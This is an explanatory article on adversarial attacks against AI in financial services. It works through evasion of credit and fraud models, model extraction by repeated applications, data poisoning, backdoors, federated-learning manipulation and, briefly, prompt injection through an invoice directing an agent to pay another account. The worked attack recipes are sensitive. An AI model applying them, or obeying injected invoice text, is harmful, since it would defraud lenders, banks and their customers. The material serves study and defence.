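# Adversarial vulnerabilities of AI in financial services and the shared databases that record them

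## Where finance uses AI and what counts as a vulnerability

Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide whom to lend to, which payments to stop, what to buy and sell, and whether new customers are who they claim to be. Many of these systems are statistical models that firms have trained on past cases, and a growing number are language models, which read and write text. Both kinds can fail by accident, but an adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make them fail deliberately. For example, a borrower might arrange an application so that a model underrates the risk, or a thief might feed a synthetic face to an identity check. Several public catalogues record such weaknesses and their results. They include the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open list of AI failures run by a US nonprofit; MITRE ATLAS, a collection of techniques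 for attacking AI systems; and the AI Incident Database (AIID), an archive of reported harms and near-harms.

Estimates of how many financial firms use AI vary widely. The latest official count for the UK comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British conduct regulator. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms said they used AI, up from 75% in 2024, but that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. The 86% also covers only respondents, not the whole sector. More than 85% of the large banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a conference speech that Machado gave in February 2026. But the British government's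 *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI. Part of the gap comes from the surveys' different dates, and much of the rest probably comes from firm size, since large firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones.

### What goes in, what comes out, what happens next

An attacker gains from a model's wrong answer only if that answer has consequences. In finance it can have many, often without human involvement. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, describes chains in which a model's output triggers the next automated step, such as blocking a transaction, approving a loan or rebalancing a portfolio.

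Credit scoring starts from an application (income, job, amount requested) and the applicant's file at a credit bureau, which lists past loans and missed payments. The model estimates the probability that the applicant will default, say within a year, and software compares that number with the lender's cut-off. If the cut-off is 5%, an applicant at 3% may get the money without any employee reading the application, while one at 12% gets a refusal. The lender may send cases near the cut-off to a human underwriter. The same number often determines the interest rate and the credit limit.

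A fraud model scores the risk of each payment in a fraction of a second, based on the amount, the merchant, the device, the location and the customer's recent habits. The payment system then approves the payment, declines it or requires further proof from the customer, such as a code sent by text message. Models that detect money laundering analyze weeks of account activity, because the sign is usually a pattern, such as many small deposits that are all sent to another country on the day they arrive. When one of these models raises an alert, an investigator reads it and decides whether to tell the authorities, but no one reviews activity that doesn't trigger an alert.

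Trading models take in prices, news and the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell) and return a forecast or an order. Execution software can send that order to the exchange long before a person could read it. Conventional trading algorithms have worked this way for decades, but firms are more cautious about letting newer AI systems make the decision. In a survey cited by ECB President Christine Lagarde, 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*.

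Identity checks are part of "know your customer" (KYC), the checks a financial firm must make before and during a business relationship. A new customer photographs a passport and takes a selfie or records a short video. One model reads the passport and checks it for forgery, another compares the passport photo with the face in the selfie or video, and a third estimates whether a live person is in front of the camera. If all the scores are high enough, the firm opens the account. An attacker who passes these checks gets an account in a false name and can use it to borrow or to receive stolen money.

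Chatbots take in the customer's message, the bank's standing instructions and any account data or policy documents the software fetches, and they produce text. Often the customer just reads the reply, though some chatbots can also freeze a card or open a complaint. Customer support is the most widespread of the uses described here. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts it at 74% of respondents, counting pilots, compared with 58% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling.

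An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a payment system or a customer database, and take several steps by itself. It reads a goal and the emails, invoices or web pages that the task involves, then returns a command that the tool carries out. Of the 105 firms that completed the full British survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) explains that most agents recommend while people decide and execute. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

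Firms' caution, more than any technical limit, seems to keep that number low. The FCA has noted that agents can already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% used agents in their business and 90% had connected AI tools to internal systems. The sample is small and covers only big firms, but these connections matter because through them a misled language model can misdirect a firm's processes.

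### The kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the standard vocabulary of attacks, which has only a few main terms.

An evasion attack gets a trained model to give the answer the attacker wants by changing the input while leaving the model unchanged. For example, a fraudster can split one large transfer into six ordinary-looking ones to evade a fraud detection model.

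Data poisoning happens earlier, by corrupting the data a model learns from so that it learns something false. If criminals get enough of their own payments recorded as legitimate, the next version of the fraud model will approve similar payments. A backdoor is a hidden rule planted in a model that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. A credit model with a backdoor could pass every accuracy test and still approve any application for an amount ending in 37. Attackers can also target federated learning, in which several firms train one model by exchanging model updates while each keeps its own data. A dishonest participant can send in doctored updates.

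Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers to many queries. HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* lists it among the threats in the NIST taxonomy. The copy may be valuable in itself, and the attacker can also practise attacks on it.

Language models are vulnerable to two attacks that people often confuse, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The injection is indirect if the text arrives in a document, web page or message, for example when an agent processes an invoice that contains an instruction to pay a different account. The person using the agent may be innocent in such cases. Video injection is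 an unrelated attack that feeds a false video stream to an identity check in place of the camera's picture.

The threat also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, including the numbers it learned in training, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* presents these as two ends of a range. A loan applicant has black-box access and typically sees only an approval or a refusal, not the score behind it.

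This gives the bank only limited protection. Zeng and colleagues include attacks in which the attacker trains a substitute model, finds a change that fools it, and then tries the same change on the real target. This can work because two models trained for the same task tend to separate good cases from bad ones in similar ways. Banks, too, sometimes lack inside knowledge of the systems they use. Lewis Silkin reports that in the British survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers.

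### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The phrase "AI threats to banks" usually refers to criminals who use AI to find bugs in ordinary software or to deceive staff. Regulators worry about this a great deal. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the ECB told the largest euro-area banks to prepare plans against AI-powered attacks, with faster software patching near the top of the list. The ECB also postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire by five months to give them time. Such attacks are outside the scope here because they target conventional programs and people rather than AI systems. The use of AI for defence is also outside the scope, though, as Zeng and colleagues point out, it accounts for most finance-facing security research.

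An attack is on a firm's AI if it targets an AI model, whatever tools the attacker uses. Using a cloned voice to fool a bank's voice-recognition system is therefore an attack on the bank's AI, but using the same recording to persuade an accountant to wire money is not, because it fools a person.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

People who report AI problems use these four words loosely, but the differences matter when someone has to decide what belongs in a database. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define them in *FLARE-AI* for an open-source reporting system they built after studying 12 existing ones. Suppose a bank's credit model sharply lowers its risk estimate once an applicant's stated time in their current job passes two years, and nobody at the bank verifies that field.

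| Term | Definition in *FLARE-AI* | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy, explicit or implicit, on safety, security or other undesirable effects of the AI system | The model rewards an unverified answer, although the bank's policy is to lend on verified facts |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a safety engineer's word | Honest applicants may round 20 months up to two years and get loans they cannot afford |
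| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a security professional's word | A fraud ring can discover the two-year step by trial and write "25 months" on every form |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | The ring takes forty loans and repays none |

Hazard and vulnerability have the same core definition. The terms differ in who uses them and, in practice, in whether an adversary is involved, so one unverified field can be both. Flaw is the broadest term and covers problems with or without malicious intent, whether or not they have hurt anyone yet. The definition of an incident is also broad enough to include a single loan granted against the bank's policy, even if the borrower repays it in full. If an analyst notices forty near-identical forms before the bank approves any of them, there is a vulnerability and a near-miss but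 no incident, so an archive that accepts only incidents would have nothing to record.

### How ordinary software handles this

Conventional software has had a shared system for naming and ranking vulnerabilities for decades. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each known vulnerability a unique identifier. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, so many separate bugs can be grouped under one type. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) is a formula that rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can act over a network, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, and how badly it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. In December 2021, for example, researchers disclosed a vulnerability in Log4j, logging software used in many corporate systems.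 It was listed as CVE-2021-44228, with a score of 10.0. A bank's security team could search its inventory for the affected versions, see from the score that it should fix this bug first, install the corrected version and tell a supplier exactly which bug it meant. AI flaws don't fit this system well, because a model that gives wrong outputs for certain inputs may have no faulty line of code to correct.

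### What is particular to finance

Much of the early research on evasion concerned images, where an attacker can change any pixel slightly and still have a valid image. Financial data are more constrained. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus equity, a debt-to-income ratio must agree with the debt and the income, and a borrower cannot create ten years of past repayments overnight. An attack therefore counts only if it is feasible, meaning that an attacker could make the change in practice and the data's rules allow it. An experiment that ignores these limits can make a model look far weaker than it is. One of Zeng and colleagues' main criticisms of general research on attacks is that it leaves out accounting plausibility and the cost of each manipulation.

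A successful attack on a financial model pays the attacker immediately. Fooling a credit model gets them a loan, whereas fooling a photo classifier only gets a photo misfiled. The attacker often doesn't need to break in, because firms invite the public to apply, pay and trade. It therefore often makes sense to judge a financial attack by whether it earns more than it costs, and a method that works one time in fifty may be profitable if each attempt costs little.

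Banks also discover a model's mistakes late. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the cardholder complains, perhaps weeks afterwards, and that a loan was bad after months of missed instalments. It may never learn that money was laundered. Until the bank finds out, the successful attack is recorded as a correct decision, and the model's measured accuracy looks fine.

Those records then become training data. An unreported fraud is labelled as an honest payment, and nobody learns whether an applicant the model refused would have repaid. Zeng and colleagues say that reusing outputs as later inputs can let a small manipulation persist and grow. Banks probably retrain their models less often than the paper's phrase "continuous retraining" suggests. In a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, only 36% said that they continuously retrain or update their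 models, and 19% had real-time monitoring for model drift, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). These figures deserve some caution because SAS and Microsoft sell software to banks and have an interest in finding gaps. Slow retraining delays the effect of poisoned data, but it also gives an attacker who has found a working evasion more time to use it.

Finally, firms keep their failures to themselves. A lender that publishes how fraudsters beat its model teaches other fraudsters the method and alarms its customers. This secrecy also hinders research, and Zeng and colleagues list proprietary data and closed deployments among the obstacles to reproducing results. Even when someone does report an AI flaw, Longpre and colleagues found that the recipients rarely pass the report on to others who are affected. According to The Legal 500, the FCA confirmed in October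 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. That should give the regulator more information, but the reports may not reach other banks, which may be using the same supplier's model.

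## Changing inputs to fool credit and fraud models

An evasion attack on a credit or fraud model is a search for the cheapest feasible change that moves a case across the model's threshold. Let x be the attacker's original record, such as a loan application or a card payment, and x′ an altered version of it. The attacker wants to

minimise c(x, x′), subject to x′ being feasible and the model accepting x′,

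where c is the cost of the alteration. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, use a close variant in which the attacker has a fixed budget and takes any feasible change within it that flips the decision. They also subtract the cost from the gain, because a thief might spend $50 to get a $2,000 payment past a fraud model but wouldn't spend it on a $40 payment.

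A toy credit model shows the arithmetic. A lender computes

s = 0.9 − 2.0u + 0.02m

and approves the loan if s is at least 0. Here u is the share of the credit limit that the applicant has used, and m is the number of months since the last missed payment. An applicant who owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit and missed a payment 15 months ago has u = 0.9 and m = 15. The score is 0.9 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −0.6, so the lender refuses.

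Repaying $3,000 lowers u to 0.6 and brings the score to 0, which is enough. Waiting also works, but each month adds only 0.02 to the score, so it would take 30 months. The applicant could also ask the card issuer to raise the limit to $15,000, which gives u = 0.6 without any repayment, but the issuer may refuse.

### Why the measure from image research fails

Research on images usually measures an attack by the distance between the original and the altered input, calculated by adding up the small changes to the pixels. A short distance means that a person still sees the same picture, but distance has no such meaning for data in a table.

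In the toy model, the smallest change that reaches s = 0 can be impossible to make. If m is divided by 120 to make months comparable with shares, so that ten years counts as 1, the shortest straight-line change lowers u from 0.9 to about 0.78 and raises m from 15 to about 33. This change is smaller than repaying $3,000 (0.19 compared with 0.30), but no applicant can make a missed payment 18 months older by the day of the application.

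Kireev and colleagues make the same point about fraud. It's unclear whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, is "imperceptible". It also may not matter, since a thief who gets $2,000 through instead of $200 doesn't mind that the difference is visible. The cost of each change matters more, and raising a field's value may cost more than lowering it.

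Many fields also have fixed values or depend on each other. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a public robustness test that includes loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. It freezes 19 fields that the lender controls and imposes 10 relationships between fields, such as requiring the monthly instalment to agree with the loan amount, interest rate and term. For card payments, *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) similarly separates raw fields, such as the amount, from aggregates that the bank calculates from the history of the card or payment terminal. A thief can choose the amount of the next payment but can change the card's average only slightly.

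Some published attacks ignore the limits on what a criminal can change. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) attacked card fraud models in which 28 of the input columns are mixtures of other fields, produced by a statistical method called principal component analysis. In one successful attack, the mixed columns moved by about 2.2 each while the payment amount barely changed. Zeng and colleagues report that the method cut the share of frauds caught by a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, from 92% to 56%. But a thief cannot set a mixture directly, and there may be no real payment that produces those values together. The result is therefore good evidence that the model is fragile, but much weaker evidence that a criminal could exploit it.

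Ignoring the rules can bias a test in either direction. The model looks too weak if researchers count impossible records as successes, and too strong if they discard those records but use an attack that was not designed to obey the rules, because most attempts then fail. For models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between resistance to attacks that ignore the rules and resistance to attacks that obey them.

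Newer benchmarks assess altered records in different ways. *TabAttackBench* (2025) scores how noticeable a change is by its proximity (roughly, how far the record moves), sparsity (how many fields change), deviation (how unusual the result looks) and sensitivity (whether the change affects fields that normally vary little). In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), Silva, Maia and colleagues give implausible records less weight and note that the field still has no universal measure of robustness. They tested their tool on network intrusion, not finance. Neither scheme assigns a monetary cost to a change, so a bank would still have to work out what an attack costs.

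### Where gaming ends and improvement begins

In the toy example, the balance has to be low only on the day the card issuer reports it to the credit bureau. One applicant might repay $3,000 from savings and keep the balance at $6,000. Another might borrow $3,000 from a relative, pay down the card, and withdraw the money ten days later to repay the relative. Even at 20% a year, ten days' interest on the relative's loan is about $16.

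Both applicants submit the same record and neither has lied. The first has less debt and is presumably a better risk, while the second has changed only the measurement. This ambiguity rarely comes up in image research, because the altered picture still shows the same object, so a changed answer is wrong. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that the true answer stay the same. They count a change as a threat if it is feasible and affordable and gets the attacker what they want. They also point out that such changes can help people whom a model has treated badly, so someone who looks for one isn't necessarily dishonest.

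The lender would struggle to distinguish the two applicants using one record, but it can make gaming the score harder. If it averages u over six monthly reports, one good report lowers the average only from 0.90 to 0.85, which adds 0.1 to the score instead of 0.6. To gain the full 0.6, the applicant has to keep the balance down for all six reports, which looks a lot like repayment. However, an honest borrower who cleared the debt last month also has to wait.

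### Attacking a model from the outside

An attacker who sees only approvals and refusals can work out the lender's rule by submitting applications. With m held at 15, seven applications, each halving the remaining range of u, locate the cut-off at 0.6, to within 0.01. Another seven at m = 40 locate it at 0.85. Two points determine a straight line, so the attacker now knows that the lender approves whenever u is at most 0.45 + 0.01m.

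This is a small example of model extraction, and it took 14 applications. Copying a real model would take far more, because it has dozens of fields and the boundary between approval and rejection isn't a straight line. Each query also needs an applicant with a suitable record. Once attackers have a copy, though, they can test changes on it for free to find the easiest one that works, and the lender sees only the final application.

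Kireev and colleagues describe an efficient search algorithm. It looks at every feasible record that differs from the current one in a single field, moves to the one that improves the model's score most per dollar, and repeats. On a dataset of about 600,000 card and online payments, keeping only the best candidate at each step succeeded as often as keeping 10 or 100. But attacking one record can take thousands of queries, and the algorithm needs the numerical score, which a lender normally hides. Attacking a copy of the model avoids both problems. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Pandey and colleagues in which a neural network first chose which fields to alter, reducing the number of queries by about 75%.

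An attacker with similar data can also train a copy of the model without querying it. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how much the attacker's data matters. They used TabPFNv2, which was trained on synthetic tables and makes predictions by reading a set of labelled example rows. With no attack, it caught 59.6% of the LendingClub loans that went bad. An attacker who had the same kind of model but only a tenth of its example rows reduced this to 46.0%. With 10,000 rows drawn from the same population, it fell to 32.6%, and with the exact rows, to 9.2%. Keeping the data secret therefore helped considerably, but even the attacker with the least data got some bad loans through.

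### What the experiments found

The LendingClub results are the most useful on credit because the attacks had to obey the data's rules. The attack method, introduced in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), first follows the slope of the model's error while correcting any rule violations, then switches to a genetic search, which mutates and recombines candidate records. Djilani and colleagues ran it against nine models. Their results include both direct attacks and attacks built on one model and tried on another. In the last column below, the attacker built the attacks on a neural network called VIME, without access to the target model.

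| Target model | Bad loans caught, no attack | After a direct attack | After an attack built on VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 70.2% | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 9.9% |

The random forest did worse against the borrowed attack than the direct one, probably because decision trees have no smooth slope to follow, so the direct attack had to rely on the genetic search alone. The forest's 27.5% under direct attack therefore reflects the attack's limits more than the model's strength. The choice of copy also matters a lot. Attacks built on STG barely hurt XGBoost, which still caught 58.5% of the bad loans.

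I'm wary of reading these figures as the share of fraudulent borrowers who would get a loan. The budget was a distance of 0.5 on rescaled data, so nobody knows if a typical successful change would cost $50 or $50,000. LendingClub had already approved every loan in the data, so the worst applicants are missing. The models also weren't very good. About two-thirds of the loans that TabPFNv2 flagged as bad were repaid.

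Feasibility is easier to define for attacks on transaction sequences, since a customer can't change past purchases but can make new ones. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tested such attacks on several datasets from large financial institutions, including one with 332,216 clients and a label for credit default. They trained the target model on 65% of the data and the attacker's copy on the rest. Clients' histories averaged 268 transactions, and adding six to the end of a history left 44% of the target's decisions unchanged. When the copy had a different architecture from the target, 64% were unchanged. When the attacker had full access to the target, 14% were unchanged.

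The purchases can be cheap. In a separate test on predicting a client's age, adding one transaction worked nearly as well when the amount was capped at 300 as when it was capped at 100,000, because the model relied more on the type of merchant. However, the count of changed decisions includes good borrowers whom the attack caused the model to classify as bad, which no borrower would pay for. Fursov and colleagues also claim that about two changes fool a model at least 80% of the time, and Zeng and colleagues repeat this figure, but the black-box results in the original paper don't support it.

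Company accounts are harder to manipulate consistently, because changing one figure forces changes in others. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Raff and colleagues that altered simulated financial reports to both raise earnings per share and lower a standard fraud indicator, while keeping the balance sheet consistent. The changes achieved both aims about half the time. The attacker could see the model's internals, so an outsider would probably do worse.

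### Defences and what they cost

The best-tested defence is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during training, gives each altered record its correct label, and adds those records to the training data. Simonetto and colleagues tried this on five neural networks with the LendingClub data. Each cell below gives the share of bad loans caught, first without an attack and then under attack.

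| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% / 7.9% | 73.9% / 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% / 0.0% | 69.5% / 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% / 2.4% | 65.5% / 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% / 53.6% | 15.6% / 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The defence appears to have no drawback for TabTransformer, but the performance of STG and TabNet collapsed, and TabNet caught no bad loans at all. The table doesn't show how many good borrowers each model refused, and a model that refused everyone would score 100% in every column. A lender needs to know both how many bad loans a model catches and how many good borrowers it refuses before concluding that the defence has little downside.

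Djilani and colleagues replaced some of TabPFNv2's example rows with attacked versions. This raised the share of bad loans the model caught under attack from 9.0% to 41.2%, though most still got through. Accuracy on all unattacked loans fell only slightly, from 68.1% to 67.5%, as did the share of flagged loans that were actually bad, from 33.9% to 33.4%.

Choosing a different model may take even less effort. With ordinary training, STG caught about two percentage points fewer bad loans than XGBoost without an attack, but 42 points more under direct attack. This result comes from one dataset and one family of attacks, but it suggests that a bank can unknowingly pick a fragile model if it compares models only on clean data.

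In cost-aware training, Kireev and colleagues give each training record an attack budget based on what the attacker would gain from it, so the model learns to resist larger changes to a $2,000 payment than to a $200 one. They found that defences which treat every record as equally valuable can leave a model more exposed to attackers who target the valuable ones. Training against these profit-seeking attackers also protected against attackers who ignore a record's value. The bank doesn't need to know the attacker's exact costs, only a figure that they won't fall below. Finding that figure may be difficult, as the $3,000 repayment that really costs $16 shows.

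Monotone constraints let a score move in only one direction as a field increases, so that, for example, using more of a credit limit can never improve an applicant's score. This removes quirks in which a worse record gets a better score. The constraints don't help with the toy example, which is already monotone in both fields. Neither Simonetto and colleagues nor Djilani and colleagues tested them, so these benchmarks don't measure how much they reduce accuracy.

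Limits on repeat applications make a search that needs thousands of queries impractical, unless the attacker controls many identities. They don't affect the model's accuracy, but they inconvenience honest customers who want to reapply. They also don't stop an attacker who trains a copy of the model on other data, as in the transaction experiment, where building the copy required no queries to the target model.

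A bank can also train a second model to spot attacks. On the credit-default data, Fursov and colleagues' detector was at least 98.8% accurate against added transactions, partly because the strongest attack kept reusing a few odd merchant types. An attacker who knew about the detector could choose more ordinary purchases. Simonetto and colleagues consider adversarial training the only reliable kind of defence because others have failed once attackers adapted to them.

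### Evidence from outside the laboratory

People often game credit scores by hand. Personal-finance guides tell readers to pay down their cards before the statement date, which is almost exactly the toy example. Some US borrowers pay to become authorised users on a stranger's credit card so that the stranger's good history appears in their credit file. Neither trick requires a copy of the model or any knowledge of machine learning.

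Evidence of computed attacks on live systems is much harder to find. Many of the experiments above used real customer data, but the researchers trained the target models themselves. A working fraud system also has hand-written rules and human investigators, as *FRAUD-RLA* notes, and an altered payment has to get past those too. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few studies of attacks on fraud detection. Banks are secretive, and a victim might have recorded the losses as ordinary fraud or bad debt, so a lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the attacks are rare.

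## Tampering with training data and stored models

An evasion attacker has to alter every application or payment, whereas someone who corrupts the training data or edits the stored model may need to act only once to profit from many later decisions. Any customer can add a few records to a bank's training data by making payments, but rewriting old records or a model file usually requires an employee's or supplier's access, or a break-in.

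### How poisoning works

Zeng and colleagues divide data poisoning into three types, according to what the attacker corrupts. The table shows how each type could affect a lender's record of a borrower who used 90% of a credit limit and then defaulted.

| Type | Original training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Label poisoning | 90% used, defaulted | 90% used, repaid |
| Feature poisoning | 90% used, defaulted | 40% used, defaulted |
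| Instance poisoning | No such borrower | An invented borrower: 90% used, repaid |

All three weaken the link between heavy borrowing and default. One record has little effect, but a few thousand could lead the lender to approve applicants it should refuse.

Training chooses the model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its answers, to minimise the total error on the data. If D is the honest data and P the attacker's records, the result is

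θ(P) = the θ that minimises Σ error(θ; x, y) over all records (x, y) in D and P.

The attacker looks for a small set P that makes θ(P) as profitable as possible. Finding the best P exactly takes a lot of computation because each candidate requires training a new model, so practical attacks use shortcuts. The sum gives a false record the same weight as a true one. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which neural networks fitted wrong labels as well as right ones.

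### Evidence from trading and insurance

An attacker can target the training examples on which mistakes cost the most. Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, using a neural network that used 30 days of Google's share price to forecast two weeks ahead and produce a buy or sell decision. They simulated a trade for each 30-day window in the training data, ranked the windows by profit, swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the least profitable 10%, and trained a new model.

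Zeng and colleagues report that the poisoning increased losses by more than 130%, but in the original paper the clean model made a simulated profit of $2,748 and the poisoned one lost $915. Profit therefore fell by 133%, and the clean model had no overall loss to increase.

The poisoned model's accuracy fell only slightly, because accuracy counts every wrong trade equally while profit depends on the size of each mistake. A firm that monitored only accuracy could easily have missed the attack. However, the experiment covered only one stock, and the attacker needed access to the training data and a trained model. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since two clean models with different random starting values scored 4.95 and 2.65 on the paper's measure of prediction error, compared with 5.8 for the poisoned model.

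*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used the simpler method of flipping labels at random. The researchers trained a random forest on 1,000,000 insurance claims. After they flipped 5% of the labels, the model's recall (the share of frauds it caught) fell from 88% to 47%. Zeng and colleagues repeat these figures correctly, but the original paper's other results are inconsistent. The poisoned model wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest claims, and 38% of the claims it flagged were fraudulent. Given the 47% recall, this implies that about 3.5% of all claims were fraudulent, but the reported accuracy of 74.5% implies about 45%.

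It's also unclear which labels were flipped. One passage mentions both fraudulent and honest claims, and another only fraudulent ones. If 3.5% of the claims were fraudulent, flipping 5% of all labels would mark about 48,000 honest claims as fraud, more than the roughly 33,000 frauds still labelled correctly, which could easily make the model perform badly. Flipping 5% of only the fraud labels would change 1,750 records, and it would be surprising if that cut recall almost in half. I'd trust that the poisoning hurt performance, but not the reported size of the drop. The abstract also credits defences with restoring 15–20% of accuracy, but the results table covers only the clean and poisoned models.

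Evidence for feature poisoning in finance is thinner. Zeng and colleagues' main example is a 2016 experiment in which Alfeld and colleagues changed recent values fed to a model that forecasts natural-gas prices. But that model was already fixed, so the experiment is better described as an evasion attack.

### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor in a credit model, an attacker could add 200 invented borrowers to the 100,000 real ones in its training data. Each invented record combines a terrible credit history with the trigger and the outcome "repaid". Nothing else in these records explains the repayment, so training links it to the trigger. The attacker then includes the trigger in a loan application.

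The model must be able to isolate the trigger. An amount ending in 37, the example used earlier, would be hard to learn if the model receives only the whole amount. A rare occupation code combined with an unusual loan purpose would probably work better. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find either trigger. If 2 of 10,000 test applications contain the trigger, the backdoor can reduce measured accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

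The strongest results come from images. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kutbi, who added a small pattern to a very small share of the training photos for a face classifier. The pattern then triggered the backdoor almost every time, while accuracy on normal photos barely changed. In a 2022 experiment, Salem and colleagues trained an image model to perform a hidden second task. The hidden task succeeded about 99% of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.5%, but on a harder pair of datasets it succeeded 73.7% of the time and lowered accuracy by 3.8%. A bank that buys its face-matching model could receive this kind of backdoor with it. Neither experiment shows that a backdoor would work as well in a model trained on a table of loan records.

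### How small corruptions add up

Retraining on live data lets outsiders influence a model through the transactions they make. Suppose a fraud model blocks payments to any type of merchant where customers have reported more than 4% of payments as fraudulent. Gift-card sellers have 50 reports in 1,000 payments, or 5%, so the model blocks them. A fraud ring then makes 300 small payments through sellers that the model doesn't yet recognise as gift-card shops, and the bank later reclassifies those sellers as gift-card shops. Nobody reports these payments, so the rate falls to 50 in 1,300, or 3.8%. After the next retraining, the model allows gift-card payments.

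An attacker can also go slowly. For example, a model might flag any transfer more than 50% larger than the account's previous maximum, which the bank updates every month. A fraud ring starts with a $1,000 transfer and increases the amount by 40% each month, moving money between accounts it controls. The seventh increase brings the transfer to about $10,500 without an alert, though the model would have flagged that amount in the second month.

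In a 2024 experiment described by Zeng and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues measured this kind of drift by adding a few malicious records in each round of retraining. The error rate was 0% after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth and 0.73% after the tenth, but 30% after the fifteenth. A bank watching the error rate would have had little warning for the first ten rounds. The data were synthetic and had only two fields, so the timing may be very different for a real model. Fifteen rounds would take almost four years at a bank that retrains quarterly.

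Banks can make slow poisoning harder by comparing each new model with both the last version and one from a year ago, using a fixed set of cases that investigators have checked. They can also delay training on recent payments until customers have had the usual time to report fraud. But honest customers' habits change too, so the comparison will produce false alarms, and the delay means the model takes longer to start detecting new kinds of fraud.

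### Federated learning between banks

Money launderers often move funds through several banks, so each bank sees only part of the chain. A model trained across banks through federated learning may catch laundering that a single bank would miss. In each round of training, a central server sends the banks the current model, the banks train it on their own data and return their changes, and the server averages them.

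Suppose ten banks each send a change to one parameter, such as the weight the model gives to overseas transfers. Nine honest banks send 0.2, and the tenth sends −6.8. The mean is

(9 × 0.2 − 6.8) / 10 = −0.5,

so one bank has reversed the direction of the update. The median, the middle value after sorting, stays at 0.2. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 0.2. Another method, called Krum, picks the update that is closest to its neighbours.

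The server has to rely on methods like these because it can't access the data behind an update. Zeng and colleagues point out that such access would break the privacy and confidentiality rules that are the reason for using federated learning. Some systems also encrypt the updates so that the server can recover only their sum. This protects customers better, but the server then needs extra cryptography to calculate a median.

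The median works perfectly in this example because the honest banks all agree. Real banks have different customers, so their honest updates might be −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with a median of 0.2. If a dishonest tenth bank sends −0.4, the median falls to 0.15, and its update is identical to one from an honest bank. Sending −6.8 would lower the median by the same amount but would attract attention, so the attacker has good reason to send a value close to the others.

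A loss of 0.05 is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every round and across thousands of parameters. Zeng and colleagues list attacks that keep pushing the model in one direction or copy the statistical pattern of honest updates. As the model drifts, honest banks' updates tend to correct it, but only for the kinds of cases in their data.

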